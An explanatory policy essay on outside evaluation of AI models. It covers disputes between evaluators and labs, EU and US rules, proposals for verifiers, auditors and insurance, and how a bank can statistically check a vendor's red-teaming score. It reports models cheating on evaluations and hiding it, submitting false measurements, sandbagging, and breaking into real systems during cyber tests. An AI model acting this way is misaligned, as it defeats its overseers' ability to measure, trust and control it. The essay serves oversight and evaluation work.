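Evaluators have nevertheless published several results unwelcome to the companies involved. In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research a lot, though by less than a factor of two. METR read a private version of the report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what it found. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also thought the overall figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private data that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

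Anthropic's public sentence was accurate but gave the wrong impression, and only someone with access to the private version could have found that out. METR was able to point this out publicly, which is good evidence that the arrangement works.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

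OpenAI has had unwelcome results too. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. This made it impossible to measure the model's abilities reliably. METR normally reports a "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time:

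| How METR counted the cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | About 11 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours |

The highest time-horizon figure is over 20 times the lowest, and METR didn't consider any of them robust. It also reported that the model sometimes concealed its misbehaviour. Companies like to advertise a long time horizon, so a report with no usable figure and a record for cheating must have been unwelcome to OpenAI.

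OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report. METR says that both sides informally understood the review as a check for confidential information, and that it did not change the report's conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

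The year before, Apollo Research had reported in *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* that GPT-5 would submit false measurements to auditors, break explicit promises and deliberately underperform in tests, though less often than o3, an older OpenAI model.

These examples are limited because nobody can count the findings that companies persuaded evaluators to drop, which is why METR's right to disclose redactions is valuable. The published criticism was also fairly mild where it mattered most commercially. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from the company's July models was low, and it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol hadn't reached the level of ability that OpenAI classes as critical in its own safety rules. It would be a harder test if an evaluator believed a model was too dangerous to release and the company had already set a release date.

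### Irregular and the risk of sharing one contractor

Outside evaluators can also cause accidents. In mid-2026, models from several laboratories broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Reports linked incidents at several of these laboratories to the same testing contractor, Irregular, which OpenAI had named as one of its outside assessors in 2025.

Tests of this kind are supposed to take place in a sealed environment with imitation targets. In a September post, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic explained that its models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic also blamed the models for discounting evidence that their surroundings were real.

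Responsibility in such a case is shared. Whoever builds the test environment has to make sure it is sealed. The laboratory that supplies the model should check this before the test begins and watch what the model does, since it knows better than anyone how capable the model is. When a laboratory contracts the test out to a specialist, each side may assume that the other has checked the connection.

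When rival laboratories use the same specialist, accidents can become less frequent but affect all of them at once. Suppose that any contractor has a 5% chance in a given year of leaving an environment open. If four laboratories use four separate contractors, the chance of at least one accident is about 19%, but the chance that all four laboratories are affected is about 1 in 160,000. If they all use the same contractor and set-up, the chance of an accident falls to 5%, but any accident affects all four. The average number of laboratories affected is the same in both cases, but laboratories that share a contractor can't easily lend each other a working alternative after an accident.

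If one firm tests most of the leading models and overlooks a kind of attack, no competitor's report will reveal the gap. Sharing an evaluator also has advantages, because one that has tested several companies' models can compare them by the same method, and few firms have the skill to do this work.

METR is in a similar position, since it works with both Anthropic and OpenAI and has also examined Google and Meta. METR (2026) disclosed in August that in March attackers had stolen a key for using public models, and that in May they had probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. It believes they got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. A more successful attack could expose several rivals' secrets at once, so those companies have a legitimate reason to limit what they share with METR. METR also reported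 that an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

### What an ordinary customer learns

These reports can be useful to a bank choosing a model for a customer-service assistant. For example, METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol is a good reason not to let that model mark its own programming work. Reports from METR or Apollo are also harder to dismiss as marketing than a score from the vendor's own tool, particularly when they criticise the vendor.

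But the evaluators mostly look for different dangers than the ones a bank faces. OpenAI's first embedded assessments focus on models during training and internal use, and test whether a model might deceive its developer or escape its monitoring. A bank is more likely to worry that its assistant will give bad mortgage advice or tell one client another's balance. The tasks announced for the four assessors don't include checking the testing tools OpenAI offers customers, such as Promptfoo.

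The evaluators also don't see the bank's application, including the instructions the bank wrote, the filter it bought, and the files and tools it let the assistant use. These details can change how the model itself behaves. Apollo Research found that the goals in GPT-5's standing instructions significantly influenced how deceptive it was. A developer who tells the same model to close as many sales as possible may therefore get an assistant that behaves in ways METR and Apollo have never tested.

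## What laws require and what reformers propose

METR and the other outside evaluators work at Anthropic and OpenAI because those companies invited them. As of December 2026, the main AI laws in Europe and the United States rarely require outside testing. Most let a company test its own system, or only require it to disclose whether an outsider took part. Reformers have proposed stricter systems built on government-licensed verifiers, auditors with deep access to a company's secrets, or compulsory insurance.

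### When the EU lets a company assess itself

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, marks exams or decides who gets a loan. These duties fall mainly on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. If a small firm builds a hiring tool on one of OpenAI's GPT models, that firm is the provider and must show that the tool meets the Act's requirements before selling it.

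Article 43 of the Act decides who does the checking. For most of the uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, education and credit, the provider assesses itself, as the compliance guide *Conformity Assessment (Article 43 EU AI Act)* explains. An outside body may have to take part in two situations:

- **Biometric systems**, such as remote face recognition. The provider may assess itself only if it has fully applied the EU's harmonised standards (technical rules that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request) or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved.
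- **Products that already fall under EU safety law**, such as medical devices. The AI system goes through the product's existing procedure, which may or may not involve a notified body. In the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments, lawmakers clarified that putting a high-risk AI system into a product doesn't automatically trigger an outside assessment.

For biometric systems, a lot depends on standards that mostly don't exist yet. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. That month they published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. A company certifying a face-recognition system today would therefore probably need a notified body.

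No company has to do so yet. Partly because of the missing standards, the EU postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to a European Parliament summary.

Once the rules apply, a provider could use a report from Promptfoo or Microsoft's red-teaming agent in its self-assessment. The Act requires the provider to test the system against metrics and thresholds it set beforehand, and to keep test logs and signed reports. It doesn't require the testing tool to come from a company with no stake in the result. The report wouldn't be enough by itself, since the Act also covers matters such as training data and human oversight. Microsoft's cloud scans also leave out the attacks, so their logs would give a regulator little to check.

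A notified body would treat the same report as one piece of evidence. The body must be independent of the provider and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system, and it can run its own tests if it isn't satisfied with the provider's. But the provider usually chooses and pays the notified body, as Gujarat's factories once chose and paid their auditors.

The Omnibus has an exception for corporate groups that make both a general-purpose model and a system built on it. The Commission's AI Office supervises these systems, apart from those in some sectors that have their own regulators. If such a system also needs an outside assessment before it goes on sale, the Commission is responsible for the assessment. So if Google built a face-recognition system on Gemini, it presumably couldn't choose its own assessor.

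This is the closest EU law comes to taking the choice of tester away from a vendor, but it covers very little. A hiring tool that OpenAI built on GPT would also fall under the AI Office, but OpenAI could assess it alone because hiring tools don't need an outside assessment.

### EU rules for the models

The EU AI Act has applied separate rules to general-purpose models since August 2025. The developer of a model powerful enough to pose "systemic risk" must evaluate it, including with adversarial tests, and document the results. The Act lets the developer do all of this itself.

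The Code of Practice for these models, which the Commission published in July 2025, goes further. It is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed it. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to their own tests. There are two exceptions. A developer can skip the external evaluation if the new model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if it searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator, for example after a public call open for 20 working days, but it then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

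Both exceptions are sensible. Repeating an expensive evaluation after a small update would waste the time of scarce evaluators. But both rely on the developer's own judgment. Part of the external evaluator's job was to find out whether a new model is as safe as the old one, and a company that offers little access and a tight schedule may well find no one willing to do the work. The AI Office can challenge the developer's reasons, but how well this works depends largely on how closely it reviews them.

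A report from the vendor's own tool would count towards the internal tests but not the external evaluation. A developer can also decline to sign the Code and show that it complies with the Act another way. Even signatories don't get the legal presumption of compliance that harmonised standards provide, according to European Parliament Research. The Commission hasn't yet asked for standards for these models.

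The Commission also has a stronger power, which is to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer doesn't choose the tester, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses access. But the power is meant for cases where a company's own information is insufficient or where the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, so it doesn't replace routine testing.

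### California and New York ask for disclosure

The main duties in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to assess those risks. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved.

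A developer could comply by disclosing that outsiders played little or no part. The law penalizes materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, including lies about tests, but it doesn't penalize a developer for running easy tests and describing them accurately.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law in requiring disclosure but not an outside test.

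| Rule | Whom it binds | Must an outsider test? | Would a report from the vendor's own tool do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most high-risk uses (from December 2027) | Provider of the system | No | Yes, as part of a self-assessment |
| EU AI Act, biometric systems (from December 2027) | Provider of the system | Yes, unless it fully applies EU standards or specifications | Only as evidence for the outside body |
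| EU Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable models, if they sign | Yes, with two exceptions | For the internal tests only |
| California's SB 53 | Large model developers | No | Yes, if described accurately |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large model developers | No | Yes, if described accurately |

Disclosure still has some value because customers can compare a developer that names its evaluators with one that admits it had none, and journalists can ask why it had none. But disclosure helps only if someone acts on it, and the two state laws focus on catastrophes, which few customers think about when they buy a chatbot.

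### Licensed verifiers and the FRONTIER Act

The best-known proposal would have the government license private organisations to judge developers' safety. Supporters call them independent verification organisations. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay that opposes current versions of the idea, traces it to the law professor Gillian Hadfield and the policy writer Dean Ball, and credits a nonprofit called Fathom with turning it into model legislation. Supporters argue that agencies understand AI less well than developers do, and that detailed rules go out of date faster than a legislature can rewrite them. They say private verifiers could keep up, and that competition would push them to improve.

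Connecticut went further than other states in spring 2026, with a pilot that lets its consumer-protection department approve up to five verifiers. A certificate from one of them would help a company in court, but the company could still lose. California's SB 813 would have shielded certified developers from some lawsuits, but it failed. Virginia has told a state commission to study the approach.

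Legal benefits like these could make the conflict of interest worse. If a certificate protects a developer against a lawsuit worth hundreds of millions of dollars, a lenient verifier has something very valuable to sell.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill, would bring verifiers to the federal level. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, using part of a broader draft called the Great American AI Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, though the sponsors could then reintroduce it.

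One of the bill's two checks is an annual audit of whether a developer follows its own safety framework. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would need the audit if, over the previous three years, they had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The developer would choose and pay the auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the payment couldn't depend on the result. OpenAI therefore couldn't use Promptfoo, and it probably couldn't use Microsoft, which owns a large stake in OpenAI. The bill doesn't define "financial interest", so it is less clear whether OpenAI could use a consulting firm that earns a lot from selling OpenAI's products.

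The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether the framework is good enough, which is harder than checking whether the company follows it. It would report at least every six months to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't withhold an unfavorable draft or soften it before officials saw it. The developer would have to give the verifier access to unredacted records and staff, and the verifier would have to describe any important limits on what it saw. None of the four assessors now working at OpenAI has a legal right to such access.

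### What happens when a verifier gets it wrong

The main objection to the bill is that developers would still choose and pay their verifiers. AI Frontiers argues that this gives verifiers a financial reason to be lenient. The bill does ban making payment for the annual audits depend on the result. But it leaves the rules on conflicts of interest and funding for licensed verifiers to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and does not explicitly bar developers from replacing a strict licensed verifier with a more lenient one.

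A licensed verifier would also be immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury resulting from its own willful misconduct. If a model caused $2 billion of property damage and hurt nobody, the verifier that had approved it would owe nothing. Without this immunity, few organisations as small as METR would take on the work, because one mistake could bankrupt them. But the victims would bear the loss unless they could successfully sue the developer.

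Supporters can reply that a verifier could lose its licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke it if the models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate earlier findings, which resembles the rechecks in Gujarat. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the AI industry.

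Together, these safeguards are stronger than anything in the current agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI, but they depend heavily on the Under Secretary. Gujarat's regulator could also strike off dishonest auditors, but it barely read their reports. An official may hesitate to revoke a licence if only three or four verifiers exist and the largest developers all need one.

It may also be hard to show that a verifier was wrong. The bill treats a model's risk as acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh the chance and size of a catastrophe. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $5 billion and could cause a $100 billion disaster. Its risk is acceptable if the chance of disaster is below 5%. One honest expert might put that chance at 1% and another at 10%, and so reach opposite conclusions. A developer that can choose between them will probably choose the first. The Center for Democracy and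 Technology, a civil liberties group, warns in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it is still notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

Scarce expertise is another problem. The duty to hire a verifier would start one year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with capacity to take on work, so if nobody qualifies, the duty never begins. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) reply in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and the big audit and cybersecurity firms already have much of the talent, and that a law would create demand for more. Freedman runs Fathom and Hadfield developed the idea, so they are not neutral, but their point about demand is plausible. However, several of these organisations have ties to the AI companies, and applicants would have to show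 their independence from the industry. Applying that test more strictly would leave fewer verifiers.

Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, adds that the bill lacks both truly independent verification and a requirement to record events as they happen. The bill does make developers and verifiers keep their reports and supporting material for five years, but this is of limited use if nobody recorded the important facts at the time. Freedman and Hadfield recount that Anthropic discovered its accidental break-ins months later, when it went back through its records after OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident. Without those records the company might have found nothing, and even with them it found the break-ins only once it had a reason to read them.

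Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far because it can adapt as models change. He likes that it licenses verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law. That flexibility is useful, but it also leaves much about the verifiers' independence undecided.

OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). It could have reasons to support even a strict bill. A company that already pays for outside assessors may want its competitors to face the same cost. The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers over catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, which would probably displace much of what California and New York now require. A developer could reasonably prefer one demanding federal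 rule to several different state ones.

Congress could meet much of the objection with a fairly small change. The bill already has large developers pay fees to fund a federal register. A similar fee could go into a common pool, which the Under Secretary would use to pay verifiers after assigning them to companies. There are so few verifiers that the assignments could hardly be random, but developers would no longer hire their own.

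### Auditors with deep access

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits that cover more than catastrophic risks. Auditors would also look at misuse, information security, harms to society such as addiction to AI, and unintended behaviour such as giving users false medical information. They would examine the whole company, because much of the danger can come from poor security or bad decisions that no test of a model would reveal.

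The proposal's most useful idea is a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels", which tell readers how much an audit can prove:

| Level | What it means | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and mainly judge a particular system | The best of current practice; recommended as a baseline |
| 2 | More access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of the whole company | Recommended soon for the leading developers |
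| 3 | Auditors take still less on trust and examine more of the company | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A customer who saw "level 1" on a clean report would know that the auditor had relied mostly on what the company said. Reports from built-in testing tools carry no such label, and they would fall below the bottom of this scale because no outside party takes part.

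Brundage and colleagues propose several rules to keep auditors independent. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships with AI companies, and people moving between auditors and AI companies, in either direction, would have to wait out a cooling-off period. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor. Auditors would also choose their own measures instead of confirming the ones a company had picked, which directly addresses the problem of vendors' defaults. Audit findings would expire when the facts behind them changed, for instance after a major model update.

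Payment is the weakest part of the auditing scheme that Brundage and colleagues propose. They accept that auditors who depend on the companies they audit have a conflict of interest, and they urge others to explore alternatives, but they don't require a particular payment model. Until someone develops an alternative, the company being audited would usually pay. An auditor could lose its accreditation if it were wrong. Brundage and colleagues also want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, as long as those auditors follow best practice and victims still have someone to sue.

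To check the auditors, some reformers propose a nonprofit modelled on the body that has overseen American accounting firms since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The government would approve its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This is probably better than leaving the job to one government official, because a specialised body could build experience and hire experts more easily. But it would recruit from the same small pool of people as the auditors and the laboratories.

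Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that could gain from such a system, including METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and an insurer, the AI Underwriting Company, which is a reason to read their estimates of demand with some care. Their potential gain doesn't undermine the independence rules, which would restrict those same organisations.

A rough calculation suggests that cost is a weak argument against deep audits, though a company might also object that there aren't enough people to do them. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic took one person about half a year and answered one question. Doing a similar amount of work twice a year on each of the four kinds of risk would take about four full-time people per company, or $2 million a year at $500,000 each. A developer that meets the FRONTIER Act's highest threshold spends more than $3 billion a year on AI, so the audits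 would cost less than 0.1% of that. Such a company could easily afford them even if they cost ten times as much.

The shortage of people is more serious. Auditing ten companies would take about 40 experts who understand the most advanced models, have no ties to the companies and will work for less than the companies pay. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit firms share the work through consortia and subcontractors, and that the industry set up a formal accreditation programme. This should help within a few years, but until then a rushed expansion could produce auditors who merely tick boxes, as they acknowledge.

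Companies also worry about leaks, with some reason, since attackers have tried to get into METR's systems. Auditors could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises without taking copies. That would protect secrets, but nobody else could check how the auditor interpreted the material.

### Making developers buy insurance

AI Frontiers offers a different answer to who should choose the tester. It proposes a law requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would estimate how likely the developer is to cause harm, set a premium, and perhaps require certain safeguards or an outside test. Because the insurer would have to pay victims if it underestimated the risk, it would want any tester it hired to report problems.

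If a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion disaster, the average cost is $100 million a year. An insurer that believed an overly optimistic test report and put the chance at 0.1% would charge about $10 million a year and lose $90 million a year on average, so it has a strong reason to pay for a better test. Under the other two proposals, a tester that makes the same mistake stands to lose at most its licence and future fees.

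Trout (2024) describes a scheme for disasters in which developers that train models above a certain size would have to pay a fee for each training run, priced according to risk. Trout suggests basing the fee on effective compute, a measure of computing power that also accounts for better algorithms. Officials could calculate this fee even if no disaster had ever occurred. But if compute were the only factor, a careful developer and a reckless one would pay the same for runs of equal size, and neither could lower its fee by testing more thoroughly.

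The usual objection is that insurers don't know enough to set a price. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that insurers can't see which models their customers run, what they use them for, or whether the promised safeguards exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers never developed good ways to verify their customers' security. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have already asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

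An insurer that covers many companies has more reason to pay for safety research than any one of them, because it saves money whenever the research prevents a claim from any of them. The Institute for Law and AI compares this to fire insurance. A fireproof house also protects its neighbours, which doesn't benefit the owner but does benefit an insurer that covers the whole street. Insurers could pay for the tests and data they now lack, and a law that made cover compulsory would give them enough customers to justify the expense.

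This works much less well for rare disasters. If a disaster had a 1% chance of happening each year, an insurer that priced the risk ten times too low would still have about a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim. During that time, its lower premiums would probably draw customers away from a more careful rival. An insurer also pays only up to the policy's limit, so if a policy covered the first $1 billion of a $10 billion disaster, the insurer would have no financial reason to care about the other $9 billion.

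The argument for insurance is stronger for ordinary harms. Wrong mortgage advice, leaked records and files mistakenly deleted by agents are common enough to produce claims every year. After a few years, an insurer could compare systems that had passed a particular vendor's test with systems that hadn't. If claims were equally expensive for both groups, the insurer would learn that the test was worthless and stop giving discounts for it. Insurers' claims files could also become the public record of failures that AI still lacks, though insurers would probably have to be forced to share them.

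| | Licensed verifiers (FRONTIER Act) | Deep-access auditing | Compulsory insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the tester | Developer, from a licensed list | Usually the developer, under standard terms | Insurer, which the developer chooses |
| Who pays | Developer | Usually the developer, until someone develops an alternative | Developer, through its premium |
| Who loses money if the tester is wrong | Verifier loses its licence but seldom owes damages | Auditor may lose its accreditation | Insurer, up to the policy limit |
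| Who checks the tester | Under Secretary of Commerce | A new oversight body | Insurer, whose own money is at risk |

The proposals could work together. Freedman and Hadfield argue that insurers can't price catastrophic risk until a trusted third party measures it, so licensed verifiers would have to come first. An insurer could also hire the verifier, which would remove the main objection to the FRONTIER Act. For catastrophic risks, verifiers that the government assigns and pays from a common pool look like the best choice, since insurers would learn too slowly. For the everyday failures that most customers face, insurance seems more promising.

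### Sellers of testing tools stay outside the rules

Almost all of these rules and proposals are aimed at companies that develop large models. Scott Franklin, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that the bill focuses "only on the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models". The bill would cover OpenAI because it develops GPT, but it wouldn't affect how OpenAI runs Promptfoo. Security companies such as Zscaler and CrowdStrike would probably have no duties under it. It also covers only risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in damage. The harm from a red-teaming tool missing half of a bank chatbot's privacy leaks would be far below that threshold.

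The EU's high-risk rules cover many everyday uses, but they make the system's provider responsible. If a hiring tool discriminates after passing a vendor's scan, the regulator will pursue the firm that sells the hiring tool. The seller of the scan would face only general law, such as the rules against misleading advertising, and any claims its contract with the customer allows. Contract terms often protect the seller, as Microsoft's disclaimer about legal compliance does.

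A simple rule for testing tools could require sellers to publish how often their judge misses harmful replies and to give customers a full record of every attack and response. The FRONTIER Act would probably leave states free to pass such a rule for ordinary harms, because its ban on state laws covers only duties that concern catastrophic risks. It would also let states set their own conditions when they buy AI systems, so without waiting for Congress, a state could refuse to accept a safety report if one company had supplied the model, the attacks and the judge.

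## How a customer can check a vendor's test result

The law rarely requires anyone outside the vendor to check a built-in testing tool, so a customer who doubts a report usually has to check it alone. This takes some staff time and a little arithmetic, and it works only if the customer can see what the tool sent and what it received.

In this fictional example, a bank runs a customer-service agent on a vendor's cloud platform. The agent can look up balances, explain mortgages and block lost cards. Before launch, the bank uses the platform's built-in testing tool, which sends 1,000 attacks, 50 in each of 20 categories. The report gives an attack success rate (ASR) of 3%, or 30 successes, none of them in the category for leaks of customer data. The same calculations would work on a real report.

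### Get the record behind the score

The bank should start by asking the vendor for:

- every attack in the form the agent received it, with the full reply and any tool calls
- the judge's name, version and instructions, and its verdict on each reply
- the settings, including the number of tries per attack, the rule for counting a success, the languages and the guardrails in use
- the number of attacks that ended in an error

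Errors matter because a tool may count an attack that timed out as a failed attack. If 200 of the 1,000 attacks had received no reply, the ASR among the rest would be 30/800, or 3.75%.

The bank should also ask for results with the guardrails switched off. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that AI developers should report test results from both before and after they add safeguards, since a model can look safe either because it lacks a dangerous ability or because something blocks it from using one. Similarly, if the bank's agent is safe only because a filter catches the attacks, it has no other defence against anyone who gets past the filter.

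If a vendor refuses to hand over the attacks, as Microsoft does with its cloud scans, the bank could ask to read them on the vendor's premises, or repeat the test with a tool that keeps a full record. If it can do neither, it shouldn't rely on the score for an important decision.

### Have people label a sample

Next, bank staff read some of the replies and decide for themselves which are harmful. They should agree on a written definition of harm beforehand and work without seeing the judge's verdicts. Two people should label each reply, with a rule for settling disagreements.

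A purely random sample would consist almost entirely of harmless replies, so the staff read all 30 replies that the judge scored as successful attacks, plus a random 388 of the other 970. They find that 25 of the 30 are harmful and 5 are false alarms. They also find that the judge missed 10 harmful replies among the 388. Since they read two-fifths of that group, all 970 probably contain about 25 harmful replies.

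| | Judge scored as success | Judge scored as failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 25 | About 25 | About 50 |
| Harmless | 5 | About 945 | About 950 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

So about 50 attacks succeeded, and the ASR is closer to 5% than 3%. Because the estimate is based on only 10 missed replies, the true figure for this scan could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 7%.

The table also gives the judge's two error rates. Its sensitivity, the share of harmful replies that it catches, is 25/50, or 50%. Its specificity, the share of harmless replies that it correctly scores as harmless, is 945/950, or about 99.5%. With these the bank can correct any score from the same judge:

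corrected ASR = (observed ASR + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the bank's report, this is (0.03 + 0.995 − 1) ÷ (0.50 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.025 ÷ 0.495, or about 5.1%. (The difference from 5% comes from rounding the specificity.) The top of the fraction removes the false alarms, and dividing by the bottom scales the result up to account for attacks the judge missed. This is the formula Chouldechova and colleagues used for the measured ASR, solved for the real ASR. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for imperfect screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied it to language models used as judges.

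The bank could read the answer for this scan off the table, but the formula lets it correct later scans without labeling more results. If next month's scan reports 2%, the corrected figure is about 3%. This works only while the judge makes mistakes at the same rate, so the bank should label a new sample whenever the vendor changes the judge or the bank changes the agent's model.

The staff read every reply that the judge flagged but only two-fifths of the others, so missed attacks are underrepresented in the raw counts. The staff labelled 35 replies as harmful, of which the judge had caught 25, and the 71% sensitivity these counts give is too high. Putting them into the formula would give an ASR of 2.4%, which is lower than the vendor's own figure.

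The correction can also help the vendor by lowering the ASR. When the ASR is low, the corrected figure depends heavily on the judge's false alarm rate. If the judge's specificity were 98% instead of 99.5%, the corrected ASR would be 2.1%. At 97%, false alarms alone could account for all 30 reported successes.

A bank without access to the transcripts may still be able to measure the judge, by giving it a separate set of replies that people have already labelled. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the resulting uncertainty. Leaving out their adjustments for small samples, it is:

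standard error = √[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the observed ASR, θ the corrected ASR, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity. The scan contains n attacks, and people have labelled m₁ harmful and m₀ harmless replies. The true rate should lie within 1.96 standard errors of θ about 95% of the time. With 1,000 attacks, 50 harmful replies and 400 harmless ones, the range is roughly 2% to 8%. The range is wide, but the bank can see from it that the real rate may be more than twice the reported one.

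Correction doesn't help much when the judge is bad. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the corrected result becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. If both were 55%, the correction would divide by 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the observed ASR would become ten points in the corrected one. The bank would do better to ignore such a judge and estimate the rate from its own labels.

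### What a zero can hide

The report shows no successful leaks of customer data in 50 attempts. To see how much comfort to take from this, the bank can ask how high the true success rate r could be and still give 50 failures in a row 5% of the time:

(1 − r)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so r ≈ 5.8%

A shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of tries, which gives 6% for 50 tries. To push the limit below 1%, the bank would need about 300 attacks without a success, and for 0.1% about 3,000. These figures assume that the judge makes no mistakes. If it misses half of all harmful replies, 50 attacks that all appear to fail are compatible with a true success rate of nearly 12%.

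The attacks must also differ from one another. Suppose the 50 attempts are really ten requests, each disguised in five ways, and the disguises make no difference to the outcome. Zero successes in 50 attempts is then only as informative as zero in ten, and the upper limit on the attack success rate rises to 26%.

A report with many categories will usually show no successful attacks in some of them by chance. If every attack had a 3% chance of producing a success that the judge detected, each of the 20 categories would have a 22% chance of showing none, so about four would show none. The bank therefore shouldn't conclude that its agent is especially good at protecting customer data because that category is one of them. It would do better to spend its budget on another 300 attacks in the two or three categories where a failure would do the most harm.

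### Run a second tool from another owner

Running more attacks from the same tool can't reveal weaknesses to kinds of attack the tool doesn't include. The bank therefore runs a second tool from an owner that sells neither the platform nor the model. It uses a judge from a different model family to limit self-preference. Agent Security Index lists ten open-source options, including Giskard, DeepTeam and A.I.G, from the Chinese company Tencent.

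The bank checks every finding by hand and groups attacks that exploit the same weakness, such as revealing a balance to anyone who claims to be the account holder's spouse. The vendor's tool found 20 weaknesses and the second tool found 15, with 6 in common, so together they found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29.

The overlap gives a rough idea of how many weaknesses both tools missed. Of the 15 that the second tool found, the first had also found 6, or 40%. If the first tool finds about 40% of all weaknesses, and it found 20, there should be about 50:

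estimated total = 20 × 15 ÷ 6 = 50

That leaves about 21 that neither tool found. Ecologists call this method capture-recapture and use it to count animals. Software engineers have also used it to estimate how many defects remain after several people have inspected a document.

The estimate is rough because it relies on only six shared weaknesses. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes a version for small numbers that adds 1 to each count and subtracts 1 at the end: 21 × 16 ÷ 7 − 1 = 47. The usual 95% range around that figure runs from the 29 already found to about 67.

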